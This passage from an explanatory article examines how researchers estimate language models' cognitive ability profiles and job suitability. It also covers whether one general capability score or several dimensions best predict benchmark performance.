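The rule is plausible for many tasks. For example, a system that writes beautifully but can't put the steps of a delivery schedule in order will produce a bad schedule. However, Prunty and colleagues chose the rule using simulations, not because it best explained real systems' mistakes. They invented 20 artificial systems with known abilities, simulated their answers, and looked for the setting that let the model recover those abilities most reliably. At that setting, the correlation between true and estimated abilities was between 0.76 and 0.92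 for each dimension. But each simulation used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, so it couldn't show whether real systems follow that rule.

The simulation also showed that a profile's shape is easier to estimate from the items than its level, because raising every ability and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The estimated levels correlated with the true ones at only 0.12 when each artificial system had its own constant, but at 0.98 when all systems shared one. The correlation for shape was 0.92 in both cases.

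### Peaks and valleys in six systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). The table shows averages over all six.

| Dimension | Estimated ability | Accuracy on items that require it | Share of items that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% | 99% |
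| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% | 42% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% | 50% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% | 94% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% | 92% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% | 36% |

The systems differed most in planning and control, and much less in knowledge and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated planning ability of 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best, Gemini 3 Flash.

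The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Nearly every item requires both semantic memory and instrumental reasoning, so accuracy is almost the same for the two (59.0% and 56.8%), yet the estimated abilities are 5.59 and 1.22. The model estimates that gap from how success changes as each demand rises. The three weakest dimensions are the hardest to separate from the others, since an error in one of those estimates tends to come with an error in another. The general division between knowledge and planning is more trustworthy than the exact order of the weakest dimensions.

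No people took the battery, so these peaks and valleys are not measured against a human baseline. Prunty and colleagues wrote the rubrics with human populations loosely in mind, using level 1 for demands most adults could meet and level 5 for those only a small minority could. But they don't claim that the levels match actual shares of people, or that level 4 in one dimension equals level 4 in another. If the planning rubric happens to be stricter than the knowledge rubric, planning will look weaker in every system. They propose giving suitable samples of the items to people in the future, which would show whether the valleys are also weaknesses compared with workers.

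### From job ratings to suitability

The other half of the study did involve people, who described their work. The researchers collected 539 questionnaires from employees of partner companies and people recruited online, and kept 410 after quality checks. Respondents worked in six kinds of job, including warehouse work, programming and hospitality. Each chose the five most important of 18 activities, such as checking, problem solving or building rapport. For each activity, they then designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

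Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points in almost every activity. The company and online samples gave similar answers, with an average correlation of 0.80 between their ratings of the same activity. This suggests that the ratings are repeatable, though both groups could have overlooked the same things.

To calculate suitability, Prunty and colleagues turned the points into weights w that add up to 1, and used them to average the system's abilities c on the logarithmic scale:

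log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

This formula averages strengths and weaknesses, although the study used the weak-ability rule to estimate the profiles. The formula can therefore give the same score to two systems that have very different chances of success under that rule. Suppose an activity gives equal weight to language and planning. A system with abilities of 6 and 0 has the same log suitability, 3, as one with 3 and 3. If a task demands level 3 in both, the margins are +3 and −3 for the first system and 0 and 0 for the second. The weak-ability rule gives the first system a 9% chance of success and the second a 50% chance.

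Users can adjust the formula to give weak abilities more influence, which Prunty and colleagues treat as a policy choice. When they varied this setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first in nearly every activity. But employers can't use a stable ranking to decide whether to hand over a task, because every system in it may be unsuitable.

Another weakness of the weights is that they record how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Language matters for both answering a routine email and drafting a merger contract, but the contract demands far more of it. Workers also rarely chose object permanence, probably because they use it without noticing. The abilities in which AI systems are weakest may therefore count least in the suitability score.

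Prunty and colleagues have not checked their suitability scores against real work. They describe the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot, not as probabilities of success. A first check could compare the scores with models' results on GDPval. An employer could run a better check by giving several systems the same tasks and recording which ones fail.

### One general score or several

In the workplace study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. They also had the highest average abilities, in the same order. A buyer who knew only those averages would have made the same choice, so it is unclear whether the extra dimensions are worth measuring.

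Benchmark results suggest that a single score predicts much about how a model will compare with others on new tasks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed, this means that the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on another about 77% of the time. For benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, the median correlation was 0.79, which corresponds to about 80%. For those in different categories it was 0.68, or about 75%, so knowing that two benchmarks test the same kind of skill improves the prediction only slightly.

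Because of these correlations, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles an item response model with one ability, with whole benchmarks as the items. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that converts that single score into an expected score on the benchmark. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), an older analysis of 77 open models, kept three components, which together explained about 97% of the variation. It interpreted them as general capability, reasoning and programming.

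A common factor this strong could reflect a real general capability. More computing power, better data and better training methods may improve a model at almost everything, in which case a high index should carry over to new kinds of tasks. But the benchmarks may also be too similar to one another. If so, the index could predict performance on the next benchmark of the familiar type but fail to predict it on a different kind of task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* calls the factor strong evidence of a general capability, and also a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

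The choice of models can also strengthen the common factor. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period will correlate more highly. This can hide real differences among current models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured the effect using 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. Release date accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score predicted by release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Much of the common factor therefore remains after accounting for progress over time.

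Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, smaller component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on this component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, do relatively well at tasks that require a series of actions and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

Zhu tested whether these smaller dimensions improve predictions. He removed each benchmark in turn, extracted one or three factors from the other 11, and used them to predict the missing scores of models he had also left out of the calculation. He focused on four benchmarks of economically useful work, including GDPval. With the linear methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The variance of the scores is about 1, so the extra factors explained roughly another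 4% of the differences between models. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three.

The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the gain was not specific to economic work. The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark with the other three still in the data, and did not try to predict all four from academic tests alone. Either method might do better in that test, which would be closer to an employer's situation.

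Scores on several dimensions add little to a good general score for deciding which of two models is better overall. They are more useful for deciding which tasks to give a particular model. Average accuracy doesn't show which items the model will fail, whereas ADeLe's demand ratings could put 75% to 84% of pairs of items in the right order.

A general factor can also exist across models that all have jagged profiles. For example, three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on a knowledge test, and 20%, 30% and 40% on a vision test. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models. But if people average 50% on the knowledge test and 90% on the vision test, every model is above the human average in knowledge and far below it in vision. The correlation doesn't show this because it is calculated only from the models' scores.
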